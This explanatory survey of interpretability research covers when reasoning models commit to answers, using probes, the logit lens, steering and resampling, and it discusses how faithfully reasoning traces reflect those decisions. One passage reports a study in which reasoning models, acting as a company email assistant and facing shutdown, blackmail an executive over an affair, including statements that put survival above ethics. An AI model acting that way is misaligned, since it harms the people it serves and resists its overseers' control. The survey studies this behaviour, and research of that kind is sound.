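To measure the pattern, they fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy, took the difference between the slopes at every 5 percent of the trace, and averaged the absolute differences. For example, if the monitor's accuracy rises from 20 to 95 percent over a trace while the probe's rises from 85 to 97 percent, their slopes over the whole trace are 0.75 and 0.12, a difference of 0.63.

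| Model | Questions | Gap, probe and monitor | Gap, forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b | MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b | GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On the harder questions, the gap almost disappears for R1, but about half of it remains for gpt-oss-120b. The contrast between easy recall and genuine reasoning is therefore much less clear in gpt-oss-120b. The methods can also disagree when the gap is zero, as they would if the probe stayed 20 points ahead of the monitor throughout the trace.

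Two features of the setup could affect these figures. The monitor was instructed not to solve the question and to answer "N/A" rather than guess early, so it would lag even where the text leaned slightly toward an option. The probes used on GPQA-Diamond were trained on MMLU-Redux and averaged only 68 percent accuracy on GPQA-Diamond for R1 and 51 percent for gpt-oss-120b. A weak probe can make an answer seem to arrive later than it did. But the forced answers needed no training and gave similar gaps, so the weaker probes can't explain the contrast on their own.

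In one of R1's MMLU-Redux traces, the answer changed in the text and in the activations at about the same time. The question is what `print tuple[0]` outputs in Python 3 when the tuple's first item is 'abcd'. Python 2 prints abcd, but Python 3 reports an error because it requires parentheses. The probe initially favored option B, the correct answer for Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90 percent as the model went through the options. At step 38, the model considered the difference between the versions, and both the answer in the text and the probe's prediction changed.

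Answers were readable earlier in larger models. On MMLU-Redux, the best probe averaged 55 percent accuracy for the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1; 64, 72 and 73 percent for the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions; and 88 percent for R1 itself. In the smallest model, the answer became readable mainly in the second half of the trace. This fits Lanham and colleagues' finding that larger models more often give the same answer with and without a trace.

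Size may not be the only cause, since R1 also differs from the distilled models in design and training. Probes failed on most layers of the 14-billion-parameter model, which Boppana and colleagues think may be due to unstable training. The forced answers from the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models also became less accurate in the second half of the trace. Boppana and colleagues suggest that a model forced to answer there may rely too heavily on the calculation in progress, as in Dalton's interrupted additions.

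### Backtracking and "aha" moments

Boppana and colleagues argue that phrases such as "wait" and "I just realized" usually reflect real uncertainty rather than performance, even if R1 often has its answer from the start. They had Gemini mark backtracking, sudden realizations and reconsiderations in the traces. They then separated out the traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90 percent or more throughout. These made up 215 of R1's 522 MMLU-Redux traces and 124 of gpt-oss-120b's 514.

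| Events per step | R1, confident throughout | R1, other traces | gpt-oss-120b, confident throughout | gpt-oss-120b, other traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 0.015 | 0.033 | 0.043 | 0.068 |
| Realization | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Backtracking | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.016 |
| All three | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.053 | 0.096 |

The events were about twice as common per step in the less confident traces. The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction. But R1's overall rate of 0.038 events per step implies that the confident traces, in which the probe's prediction never wavered, contained roughly 28 percent of the steps and 15 percent of the events.

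The comparison also doesn't test for large shifts, since a trace in which the probe stayed at 80 percent throughout would count as less confident. In their lay summary for ICML 2026, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, Boppana and colleagues make the milder claim that the events are "strongly associated" with large shifts, but the table doesn't establish this either.

A second analysis counted a shift whenever the probability of the leading option changed by 20 percent between neighboring steps. In R1's MMLU-Redux traces, reconsiderations were twice as common in the ten steps after a shift as in stretches without one. This relationship disappeared on GPQA-Diamond. In gpt-oss-120b's traces, the events seemed to come before the shifts. The results changed substantially with the window length and threshold, and Boppana and colleagues conclude that the events have no consistent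 timing relative to the shifts.

*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) reports better evidence that backtracking depends on confidence, from an experiment that changed the activations. In traces from three 32-billion-parameter models, the researchers marked each "answer proposal", a sentence in which the model reaches an answer and could plausibly stop. About 87 percent of traces proposed only one distinct answer, but the average trace contained about eight proposals. A word such as "Wait" or "But" followed at least half of the proposals before the last.

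After each proposal, the model was asked to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. The difference between the average activations for 100 high ratings and for 100 low ratings served as a "confidence direction". Steering means adding a multiple of such a direction to a model's activations while it runs. Steering toward higher confidence lowered the probability that the next word would be a backtracking word by 22 to 34 percentage points, depending on the model. Steering toward lower confidence raised it by 36 to 42 points.

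Steering toward higher confidence from a proposed answer partway through the trace removed about four later proposals and 1,300 tokens on average, with little loss of accuracy. Steering toward lower confidence added nearly five proposals and about 2,500 tokens. Backtracking therefore seems to respond to something like confidence inside the model, as Boppana and colleagues suspected. But most of these traces contained no second answer, so a model can write "wait" out of real doubt without changing its answer.

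### Question difficulty or model family

Boppana and colleagues found that the gap depended on how hard the questions were, whereas Scalena and colleagues concluded that the position of the commitment boundary depends mainly on the model family. Scalena and colleagues' choice of questions probably explains much of the disagreement.

Scalena and colleagues' four question sets include no recall test like MMLU-Redux, and they dropped every trace for a question the model answered correctly without reasoning. They were therefore comparing hard questions with harder ones, and leaving out easy questions makes any effect of difficulty look smaller. They suggest that complex tasks may involve less performative reasoning, because models use more of the trace to choose among possible answers.

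The missing easy questions can't fully explain the results, because Gemma still reached its boundary much earlier than gpt-oss-20b on the same question sets. Part of that difference might come from the filter, since Scalena and colleagues applied it separately for each model and may have kept different questions for each. But models also differed in Boppana and colleagues' results, where R1 and gpt-oss-120b had similar gaps on MMLU-Redux and very different ones on GPQA-Diamond.

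The effect of difficulty may therefore depend on the model. The two studies also measured different things, since the slope gap, unlike the commitment boundary, involves a text monitor. Running both measurements on the same unfiltered questions with several model families would show how much of the disagreement remains.

### Probes that read the answer before any reasoning

In R1, probes could predict the final answer better than chance while the model was still processing the question. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes the same kind of test on five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, which were not trained to write long reasoning traces. That test used linear probes on the activations from just before the trace began.

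The results below are AUCs. For a yes-or-no question, the AUC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen "yes" case higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

| Task | Lowest AUC | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988 | 1.000 |
| Judging social behavior | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Judging sentences about sports | 0.808 | 0.961 |
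| Logical deduction | 0.688 | 0.878 |

Linear probes can evidently work well when they always read the same position. The probes did worst on logical deduction, where the models also performed worst without a trace and gained the most from writing one. This fits the idea that the models work out more of the answer in the trace when they can't get it directly from the question.

A high probe score before the trace begins has two possible explanations, and the score can't distinguish between them. The model may have already chosen its answer, in which case the trace only justifies it. Or the answer may be easy to predict even though the model still derives it in the trace.

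### Predicting whether an answer is correct

A probe can also predict whether the model's answer is right. If a model has settled on option C and the correct answer is B, a good answer probe should predict C with high confidence, and a good correctness probe should give C a low score. Training the correctness probe requires an answer key, and its output doesn't show when the model settled.

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained correctness probes on six reasoning models. They split each trace into chunks that ended in an intermediate answer, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash compare each answer with the correct one. The probe was a small neural network that read the last layer's activations at each chunk's final token. In many cases, the version they selected was linear.

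The probes worked best on mathematics, with an AUC above 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter distilled model on AIME problems. Zhang, Chen and colleagues state that every probe scored above 0.7 on the kind of problem it was trained on, but their detailed results include a score of 0.67 for an 8-billion-parameter model on KnowLogic's logic questions.

They also describe the probes as well calibrated, meaning that about 80 percent of the answers given a score of 80 percent should be correct. The average gap between score and accuracy was often 5 percentage points or less, but reached 14 points in one case on AIME.

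Probes were often less well calibrated on types of problems they weren't trained on. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on MATH did as well on grade-school problems as one trained on those problems, with an AUC of 0.83, but its AUC fell to 0.63 on KnowLogic. On AIME it still ranked answers fairly well, with an AUC of 0.76, but its scores missed the actual accuracy by 28 points on average.

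The probes had some success at predicting whether an answer would be correct before the model had written it. On MATH problems, their accuracy was 65 percent a tenth of the way through a chunk and 69 percent halfway through, and it peaked at 79 percent. The early accuracy could come partly from question difficulty, since a probe that detects easy problems will often be right when it predicts a correct answer. Comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem would remove that advantage.

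### Looking for the step where a trace fails

In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes can show where a trace went wrong. They ran Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems and resampled from many points in each trace to see whether the model could still reach the correct answer.

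This gave three types of failure. In a "capability gap", the model almost never succeeds, even from the start. In a "near miss", the model could still have recovered at every point tested. In a "PIT", recovery is possible at first, but after some step the success rate stays at or below 10 percent at every later point.

A correctness probe predicted whether traces would end in the right answer with an AUC of 0.81 for both models. But a classifier that used only 11 features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The probe's lead was below the 0.05 that Subhnil and colleagues had decided in advance to require before counting a probe as using information from the activations.

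The probe was also worst at catching some of the most serious failures. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it rated 81 percent of PITs as more likely right than wrong, compared with 47 percent of near misses. These scores don't establish how confident the model was after an irrecoverable mistake, because another probe, trained differently on the same activations, tended to give PITs lower scores than near misses.

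To locate the failing step, they trained a probe on the step itself. They compared it with a rule that always guessed the same fraction of the way through the trace. The rule had an advantage because failures tended to come late, at a median of 70 percent of the way through the smaller model's traces. The probe did no better than the rule in any of ten runs. Averaging the predictions of five probes beat the rule in one of two versions.

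The activations may still contain the information. Subhnil and colleagues identified the failing steps from only 4 to 16 continuations at each point, so some labels were probably wrong. For about half of the traces, the last activations given to the probe came from a token before the last step. The test still shows why a probe should be compared with simple rules, because a probe that had only learned that failures come late could appear to have found them.

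### Reading the layers without a trained probe

The logit lens avoids the risk that a probe has learned to solve the task itself. It takes the activations from an intermediate layer and applies the calculation that normally turns the last layer's activations into token probabilities. This shows which tokens the model would favor if it stopped at that layer.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used it at the end of each reasoning step in nine models on seven question sets. They counted the model as internally committed when the correct answer's token had a probability above 0.3, and the answer as having visibly arrived once it had appeared correctly anywhere in the trace. On average, the two signals were both present or both absent on 61.9 percent of steps.

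In some of the other 38.1 percent, the answer appears in the text but not in the lens, so that figure is not the share of cases in which the model had its answer before the text showed it. Both signals also depend on the correct answer, so a model that settles firmly on a wrong one may never count as committed.

In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the lens misses an answer that is already in the trace. Qwen2.5-14B uses an inequality to prove that an expression is at least 16, but the lens gives 16 a probability of 0. In the next step, the model writes "Therefore, the minimum value is 16" and the probability jumps to 1. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the lens may detect commitment to an answer token rather than knowledge of the solution.

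The results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, also look odd. Agreement was between 89 and 92 percent for four models and between 12 and 26 percent for the other five. A gap this wide may be an artifact of the measurement, perhaps of how the lens handles each model's answer tokens.

Li and colleagues classified 58 percent of the mismatches as "confabulated steps", in which the model supposedly continues writing after its answer has stabilized. The criterion requires only a mismatch and a change of less than 0.02 in the answer's probability, however low that probability is. A step would qualify if the answer had appeared in the text while its probability under the lens remained near zero, which is the opposite of early commitment. Li and colleagues estimate that 85 percent of the confabulated steps came from traces in which the internal answer did not lead the text by two or more steps.

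Some of the steps fit the description. In a subset of 314 traces, the answer's probability averaged 0.85 during the confabulated steps and the answer never changed. In one trace on ProsQA, a set of puzzles about finding paths through a network, the answer's probability was above 0.8 from the first step, and the 32-billion-parameter distilled model wrote more than 30 more steps. It is unclear how much of the 58 percent consists of cases like this.

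To test whether the flagged text mattered, Li and colleagues replaced a flagged step with text from another problem. Accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, compared with about 2 points when they replaced a nearby or random step. The flagged steps mattered less, though replacing any single step rarely had much effect. But on PrOntoQA, a set of logic questions, replacing flagged steps lowered accuracy by 8.8 points.

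They also report that traces helped accuracy most where agreement was lowest, with a correlation of −0.42. Without ProsQA, the correlation is +0.09, so the evidence for a general trade-off between useful and informative traces is weak.

### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe can decode an answer before that answer is settled. In the Python trace, the probe reached 90 percent for an answer the model later abandoned. Only resampling or forcing an answer later in the trace can show whether such an answer is settled.

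Decoding an answer from the activations also doesn't show that the model has computed it. Suppose a question asks how long a war lasted and the activations contain the dates 1914 and 1918. A probe with enough capacity might learn to subtract one date from the other before the model does. This is less likely if the probe is simple, or if it works on later layers but fails on early ones. A classifier that reads only the text can show how well the answer can be predicted without the activations.

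Researchers have to change the information to find out whether the model uses it. They can do this by steering the model with the weights of a linear probe, which pushes its activations toward the answer it didn't give. In Gemma 2 9B, stronger steering made the model change its answers more often. In some traces, the model stated true facts and then drew the opposite conclusion. In others, it invented facts to support the new answer. In one, it accepted the claim that the basketball player De'Aaron Fox had scored a bicycle kick, reasoning that bicycle kicks were common in basketball.

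So the direction found by the probe can affect the answer. But there are two possible explanations for the invented facts. The model may have fitted its reasoning to an answer that the steering imposed, or the steering may have disturbed the model's representations of sports, and this led to the answer. Very strong steering also made the replies incoherent.

Li and colleagues tried to remove the answer instead. They took d, the direction in the activations that makes the model produce the answer's token, and changed the activations h at one layer as follows:

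h′ = h − α(h·d)d

Since d has length 1, the activations keep (1 − α) times their original amount of d, so setting α to 1 removes it. Li and colleagues also tried 3, 5 and 10, and reported whichever setting changed the answer's probability most. At 10, the activations contain minus nine times the original amount, which pushes the model hard away from the answer. The table gives the share of responses that switched between correct and incorrect, taken from whichever of the four tested layers had the largest share.

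| Model | MATH-500 | ProsQA | GPQA-Diamond | Problems per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23% | 8% | 7% | 60 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 12% | 38% | 5% | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25% | 30% | 0% | 20 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 40% | 55% | 10% | 20 |

The largest effect, 55 percent, is 11 responses out of 20. Some of the altered responses on ProsQA became repeated fragments of the answer word, and in another the model wrote "wumpu" for "wumpus". A model that can't write the answer's token will get the question wrong even if it hadn't settled on an answer beforehand. In one case, the change turned a wrong answer into a right one, which is harder to explain as damage. An equally strong change in an unrelated direction would help show how much of the effect is specific to the answer.

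Even a clear steering effect doesn't show what a direction represents. Cheng and colleagues built a second direction from the difference between final answer proposals and earlier ones, and it changed the probability of backtracking about as much as the confidence direction did. But switching from negative to positive steering moved stated confidence by only 0.6 to 1.2 points on the 0-to-9 scale, compared with 4.3 to 6.1 for the confidence direction. If they had tested only backtracking, they could have mistaken one direction for the other.

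## Resampling to find the sentences that decided the outcome

Forcing an answer shows which answer a model would give now, whereas resampling shows which answer it would reach if it kept reasoning. Comparing resamples from just before and just after a sentence also shows how much that sentence changed the outcome.

### Answering now or continuing

Suppose a trace has reduced a problem to 47 × 86 − 19. A model forced to answer at this point may give 4,042, the product without the subtraction. If it continues, it may reach the correct answer, 4,023, in 98 of 100 attempts. Only routine arithmetic remains, even though the forced answer makes the problem look unsolved.

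*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case in a trace by a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The model had to find how many binary digits, or bits, the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four bits each and got 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. In sentence 13, the model suggested converting the number to decimal and counting the bits from there. The share of continuations that reached 19 rose sharply at this sentence. Forced answers did not reveal this sentence's importance, presumably because the model hadn't done the conversion yet and the only answer in the text was still 20.

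A forced answer can also overstate how well the model will do, because the model may later abandon a correct answer. Qwen3-235B-A22B sometimes did this on Zhang and colleagues' date problems.

### Continuing with and without a sentence

Bogdan and colleagues chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time, so that its reasoning could go either way. They collected one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. To measure the effect of a sentence, they did the following:

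1. Cut the trace just before the sentence and let the model continue 100 times. Each continuation starts with a replacement for the sentence.
2. Keep the sentence and let the model continue 100 times from just after it.
3. Discard the continuations from step 1 whose replacement means the same as the original.
4. Compare the final answers in the two sets.

Step 3 matters because a model often replaces a sentence with one that means the same thing. One replacement for sentence 13 also proposed converting the number to decimal, and it led to the correct answer. Counting that continuation as one without the plan would make the plan look less important than it was. Bogdan and colleagues represented each sentence as a vector and treated two sentences as different if their cosine similarity was below 0.8. The median similarity between originals and replacements was 0.8, so roughly half of the replacements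 counted as different.

They call the resulting measure counterfactual importance:

importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ᵢ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(Aᵢ) ]

Here Sᵢ is the sentence at position i, Tᵢ is its replacement, and ≉ means the two differ in meaning. Aᵢ is the final answer of a continuation that keeps Sᵢ, and A′ᵢ is the final answer of one that starts before Sᵢ. Each p is a distribution giving the share of continuations that reach each answer. The vertical bar restricts the first distribution to continuations in which Tᵢ differs in meaning from Sᵢ.

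The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how far one distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum of P(a) × ln(P(a)/Q(a)) over every answer a, and it is zero when the two are identical. Suppose 30 percent of continuations are correct without a sentence and 80 percent are correct with it, and all the other continuations give the same wrong answer. The sentence's importance is then 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58.

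A sentence that lowered success from 80 to 30 percent would score 0.53, almost the same. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, object that the measure doesn't show whether a sentence helped or hurt. It can also rise when continuations merely switch from one wrong answer to another. They use the advantage, a reinforcement learning term for the success rate after a step minus the success rate before it. Success can mean reaching either the correct answer or the original trace's answer. In the example, the advantage is +50 points for the sentence that helps and −50 for the one that hurts.

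Du and colleagues don't filter the replacements, so a sentence that the model would almost always write gets an advantage near zero. For example, working out one part of an expression may be essential to solving a logic problem, but if the model does it correctly in every continuation, the sentence doesn't raise the chance of success. Du and colleagues consider this correct because the advantage measures what a sentence added to what the model was already likely to do.

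### Plans, calculations and attention

Bogdan and colleagues had GPT-4o label each sentence by its function. When they measured importance with forced answers, calculations produced the largest changes. With resampling, plans and expressions of uncertainty, including backtracking, scored highest. They suggest that an earlier sentence may have already determined that the model would do the calculation. An 8-billion-parameter distilled model gave similar results.

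Du and colleagues' results only partly agree with Bogdan and colleagues'. In correct traces by Qwen3-1.7B in its thinking mode, calculations and expressions of uncertainty were the steps most likely to have a large effect. In incorrect traces, statements of the final answer were the most likely to have one, although they had the lowest counterfactual importance in Bogdan and colleagues' data. The two studies used different models and measures, so the ranking of sentence types is not yet a general finding.

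Bogdan and colleagues also used the model's attention to look for important sentences. Each layer computes attention several times in parallel, using separate sets of weights called heads, and this model has 1,920 heads in total. For each head, they averaged the attention that a sentence received from sentences at least four places later. Some heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrated on a few sentences. These heads attended most to plans, expressions of uncertainty and self-checks, and little to calculations.

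Disabling the 512 heads that focused their attention most narrowly on particular sentences reduced accuracy from 64 to 28 percent, while disabling mostly other heads in the same layers reduced it to 37 percent. These receiver heads therefore seem to matter more for accuracy than most heads do. But attention to a sentence doesn't prove that the sentence affected the outcome, and Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that a sentence's position in the trace influences its score.

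Their third method blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how much the token probabilities changed in each later sentence. In the base-16 trace, this linked the first expression of doubt about 20 to the later conclusion that the number has 19 bits, and to the explanation that leading zeros don't count. Blocking attention isolates direct effects, whereas resampling includes effects that pass through other sentences. However, the model was never trained with attention to one of its own sentences blocked, so it may behave oddly under this test.

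The table shows how well the three methods agreed, measured by a rank correlation that is 1 if two methods put the sentences in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.

| Methods compared | Average correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling and receiver-head attention | 0.22 | 0.17–0.30 |
| Resampling and blocked attention | 0.20 | 0.12–0.27 |
| Receiver-head attention and blocked attention | 0.19 | 0.10–0.28 |

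The agreement is consistent but weak, and two of these methods would often pick different sentences as most important. Bogdan and colleagues consider the correlation between resampling and blocked attention substantial, given that resampling is noisy and the methods capture different kinds of effect. That correlation rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five places apart. All three correlations concern effects on later sentences, so they don't directly confirm the scores for effects on the final answer.

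### Ideas that return after removal

The filter in *Thought Anchors* checks only the first replacement sentence. If the model leaves out a plan there but proposes it three sentences later, the continuation still counts as one without the plan. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by also checking the rest of the trace for the idea.

They studied a fictional scenario in which a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, they collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail and resampled 100 times from every sentence.

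To measure how persistent an idea is, they resample from the sentence that expresses it and look for the closest match in the new text. If the match is close enough, they resample again from the match. The number of rounds before the idea disappears is its resilience. They then recalculate counterfactual importance using only continuations in which the idea never returns. In the formula, the condition Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ becomes Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every position j from i onward.

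Statements about self-preservation, such as one putting the model's survival above ethics, disappeared after about one to four rounds, sooner than any other kind of sentence. Their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, lower than that of plans. The original measure had rated all kinds of sentence about equally. Macar and colleagues conclude that the self-preservation statements probably didn't drive the blackmail, but they don't consider the result definitive.

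The high scores for plans are harder to interpret. The model is unlikely to end up threatening the executive in a continuation that contains no plan to do so. Such plans would therefore score high on the revised measure even if an earlier sentence had made them almost inevitable.

Macar and colleagues also tested whether the source of a replacement sentence matters. In the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, they inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern or other reasons to pause. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other traces changed the outcome little on average. Sentences chosen from the model's own continuations at that point had larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. Experiments that insert outside text, such as the mistakes Lanham and colleagues added, may therefore underestimate how much the trace affects the outcome.

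This may not hold for mathematics, where 32 percent of the sentences taken from the model's own continuations had no visible effect on the text right after them, compared with 9 percent of the handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context.

### Gradual and abrupt changes

Sometimes no single sentence decides the outcome. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter distilled model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. They selected 40 questions on which the hint worked, and for each one a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt and, for each sentence in a trace, kept the text through that sentence and let the model continue from there 100 times.

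The more of a trace the researchers kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually without a jump at any one sentence. The hint seems to have biased many small choices, including whether to backtrack. With the hint present, the model wrote "Wait" 30 percent less often. Because they picked these traces by hand, the experiment doesn't show how often hints work this way.

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for the opposite pattern, a sudden change at a single token. They tested GPT-3.5, which is not a reasoning model but wrote short traces when prompted. At every token of a response, they took up to ten possible tokens with a probability of at least 5 percent each and sampled 30 continuations from each one. The answers from these continuations, weighted by probability, form an outcome distribution for that point.

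To detect abrupt changes, they measured how far each distribution was from the first one and fitted a statistical model that divides the resulting curve into segments. A response counted as having an abrupt change if the statistical model assigned at least a 90 percent probability to more than one segment.

In one response, GPT-3.5 had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. Robin Tunney, the correct answer, was the most likely outcome until token 34, where the model wrote "Mia" instead of "Robin". From then on, nearly all continuations ended with Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. In a mathematics problem, the most likely answer depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis.

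Bigelow and colleagues also estimated how easily a response could have gone differently. At each token, they added up the probabilities of the alternatives that would have substantially changed the outcome distribution, giving a total h. The chance of avoiding all such alternatives is the product of (1 − h) over every token in the response. The paper prints a different formula, one minus the product of the h values, but that would stay close to 1 when each h is small and can't produce the reported results.

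| Task | Responses with an abrupt change | Average chance of avoiding a major alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 0% | 20% |
| Joining the last letters of names | 63% | 30% |
| AQuA (algebra) | 30% | 33% |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 27% | 18% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 43% | 13% |
| HotpotQA (linked facts) | 32% | 26% |
| Story writing | 7% | 27% |

The coin-flip responses had no abrupt changes, yet GPT-3.5 had only a 20 percent chance of avoiding every token that would have changed the outcome. The alternatives the model didn't choose can't be seen in the response it wrote.

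These figures cover only about 30 responses per task, and the weighting may exaggerate some of the changes. As described, the method weights each continuation by its probability, even though probable continuations already appear more often in a random sample. This counts probability twice, so one very likely continuation could outweigh many of the others.

Du and colleagues' results suggest that gradual and sudden climbs are both common. They resampled 50 times from each step and called a climb sudden if one step made up at least half of it. Qwen3-1.7B in its thinking mode reached 59 percent of its wrong answers gradually and 24 percent suddenly. Without thinking, sudden climbs were somewhat more common than gradual ones, at 48 to 56 percent versus 39 to 46 percent across three model sizes. Part of the difference between the modes may come from trace length, since a single step makes up less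 of a longer trace. Scalena and colleagues' data included almost no wrong answers, and these figures help fill that gap.

### Sampling error

Every one of these success rates is an estimate from a limited number of continuations. Suppose the true rate is 30 percent before a sentence and 80 percent after it. With n continuations at each point, the 95 percent interval on the 50-point rise is approximately

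±1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7/n + 0.8 × 0.2/n)

With 100 continuations at each point, the margin of error on the 50-point rise is about ±12 points, so the rise is clearly large. With ten, the margin is about ±38 points, so the true rise could be anywhere from 12 to 88 points.

Filtering the replacements makes the estimate less precise. The interval widens to about ±15 points if half of the 100 continuations from before the sentence remain, and to ±29 if only ten do. Bogdan and colleagues warn that scores are unreliable when fewer than about ten remain. Counts this low are most likely where the model has little choice about what to write.

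Ranking all the sentences in a trace is harder than testing one, because some will appear to have large effects by chance. Suppose a trace has 144 sentences, none of which changes the true success rate of 50 percent. With ten continuations per position, about six sentences would still appear to change the rate by at least 50 percentage points. A sentence with a real effect of that size could easily rank below them. With 100 continuations per position, a chance change that large is practically impossible, but about eight sentences would still appear to change the rate by at least 14 points. Large effects at the top of such a ranking can be trusted, but the order of the sentences below them is mostly noise.

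Du and colleagues calculate that when the success rate is near 50 percent, comparing two neighboring points in a trace with 50 continuations each can reliably detect only changes of about 28 percentage points or more. Detecting a change of 10 percentage points would take about 392 continuations from each point.

They solve this by combining neighboring points, assuming that the success rate stays level between jumps. That way, 25 steps with 50 continuations each provide 1,250 continuations for a single estimate. In simulations, this method found the exact step of a 20-point jump 73 to 77 percent of the time and marked a step in fewer than 0.04 percent of the traces with no jump. Testing each step separately found 38 to 42 percent of the jumps and wrongly marked a step in 14 to 25 percent of the traces with no jump.

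The method can mistake a gradual change for a sudden one. In simulations where the success rate climbed steadily over five steps, it attributed the change to a single step 81 percent of the time. Du and colleagues estimate that at most 13 percent of their real traces contained such a climb. In the non-thinking traces of Qwen3-1.7B, only about 2 percent of steps had a clear effect of more than 10 points, and language models that read only the text were poor at finding them.

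Another option is to pool results from similar sentences across many traces. Macar and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B, which had to decide whether to interview job applicants. They generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé, resampled once from every sentence, and averaged the effects of sentences with similar meanings. This shows how a kind of sentence usually affects the decision, but not which sentence settled it in a particular trace.

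Resampling takes many tokens. Sampling 100 continuations from each of the 144 sentences in an average trace from Bogdan and colleagues would take about 30 million tokens, if each continuation is as long as the text it replaces. Bigelow and colleagues used about a million tokens per response. By comparison, Lorup's seven forced answers took 336 tokens.

### Influential sentences and settled answers

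The most influential sentence is the one that changes the distribution of outcomes most, and it can come long before the distribution stops changing and the answer is settled. Bogdan and colleagues treat a trace as having converged when more than 98 percent of continuations give the same answer. In the base-16 trace, sentence 13 had the highest counterfactual importance. The model first calculated 19 in sentence 41, which conflicted with its earlier result of 20, so it rechecked the conversion. Every continuation reached 19 only after sentence 73, which came 60 sentences after sentence 13.

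A plan can also settle the answer before the model can state it. Suppose a bag contains five red balls and seven white ones, and the model has to find the chance of drawing two red balls without replacement. The correct answer is 5/33. If the model wrongly decides to treat the draws as independent, nearly every continuation may multiply 5/12 by 5/12 and reach 25/144. Forced answers might not match 25/144 until the multiplication is done, so they would place the settling point at the last line of the calculation, even though the mistake that determined the answer came before any arithmetic.

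A sentence that states the answer may have almost no influence on the outcome. Ninety-nine percent of the résumé traces containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a rejection, but Macar and colleagues found that the sentence had a minuscule effect because the text before it had already determined the decision. On one résumé, a reminder that the question was only whether to interview the applicant did not state an answer, yet it raised the chance of a yes by 7.5 percentage points.

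## How readers misdate confidence

A person who has only the text of a trace can't force answers or resample, so they have to judge from the wording when the model settled on its answer. The wording can make that point seem earlier or later than it was.

### Three ways to get the date wrong

In an invented problem, a club meets every nine days, starting on a Monday, and the model has to find the weekday of the sixth meeting. The table shows the model's trace, the number of tokens written by the end of each sentence, and the answer the model gives if an experimenter cuts it off there.

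| Sentence | Text | Tokens so far | Forced answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | (no trace) | 0 | Saturday |
| 1 | It's probably Thursday or Saturday, depending on how I count the first meeting. | 17 | Saturday |
| 2 | Six meetings, nine days apart, makes 54 days. | 29 | Saturday |
| 3 | But the first meeting is on day zero, so there are only five gaps. | 45 | Thursday |
| 4 | Five gaps of nine days make 45 days, or six weeks and three days. | 63 | Thursday |
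| 5 | Wait, does the first Monday count as a meeting? | 74 | Thursday |
| 6 | Yes, the question calls it the first meeting. | 84 | Thursday |
| 7 | Let me list the days: 0, 9, 18, 27, 36, 45. | 108 | Thursday |
| 8 | So the sixth meeting is on a Thursday. | 118 | Thursday |

The settling point is sentence 3, at token 45. Once the trace states that there are only five gaps, the model can give the right answer, and nothing it writes later changes that.

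Sentence 8 is the only one that sounds like a decision, so a reader who waits for a stated conclusion will choose it, which is 73 tokens too late. The delay can be much greater in longer traces. On Lorup's hard problems, the average trace had about 8,700 tokens after its settling point but only about 1,300 after a lasting statement of the answer.

Another reader might choose sentence 1, where "Thursday" first appears, and be 28 tokens too early. That sentence only names Thursday and Saturday as candidates and gives no reason to prefer Thursday. At that point, the model would have answered Saturday. Readers who already know the final answer are especially likely to make this mistake because they can scan the text for that answer.

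A third reader might conclude from the "Wait" in sentence 5 that the answer was unsettled until the model resolved it in sentence 6. That would place the settling point 39 tokens too late, because the forced answer is Thursday both before and after the recheck.
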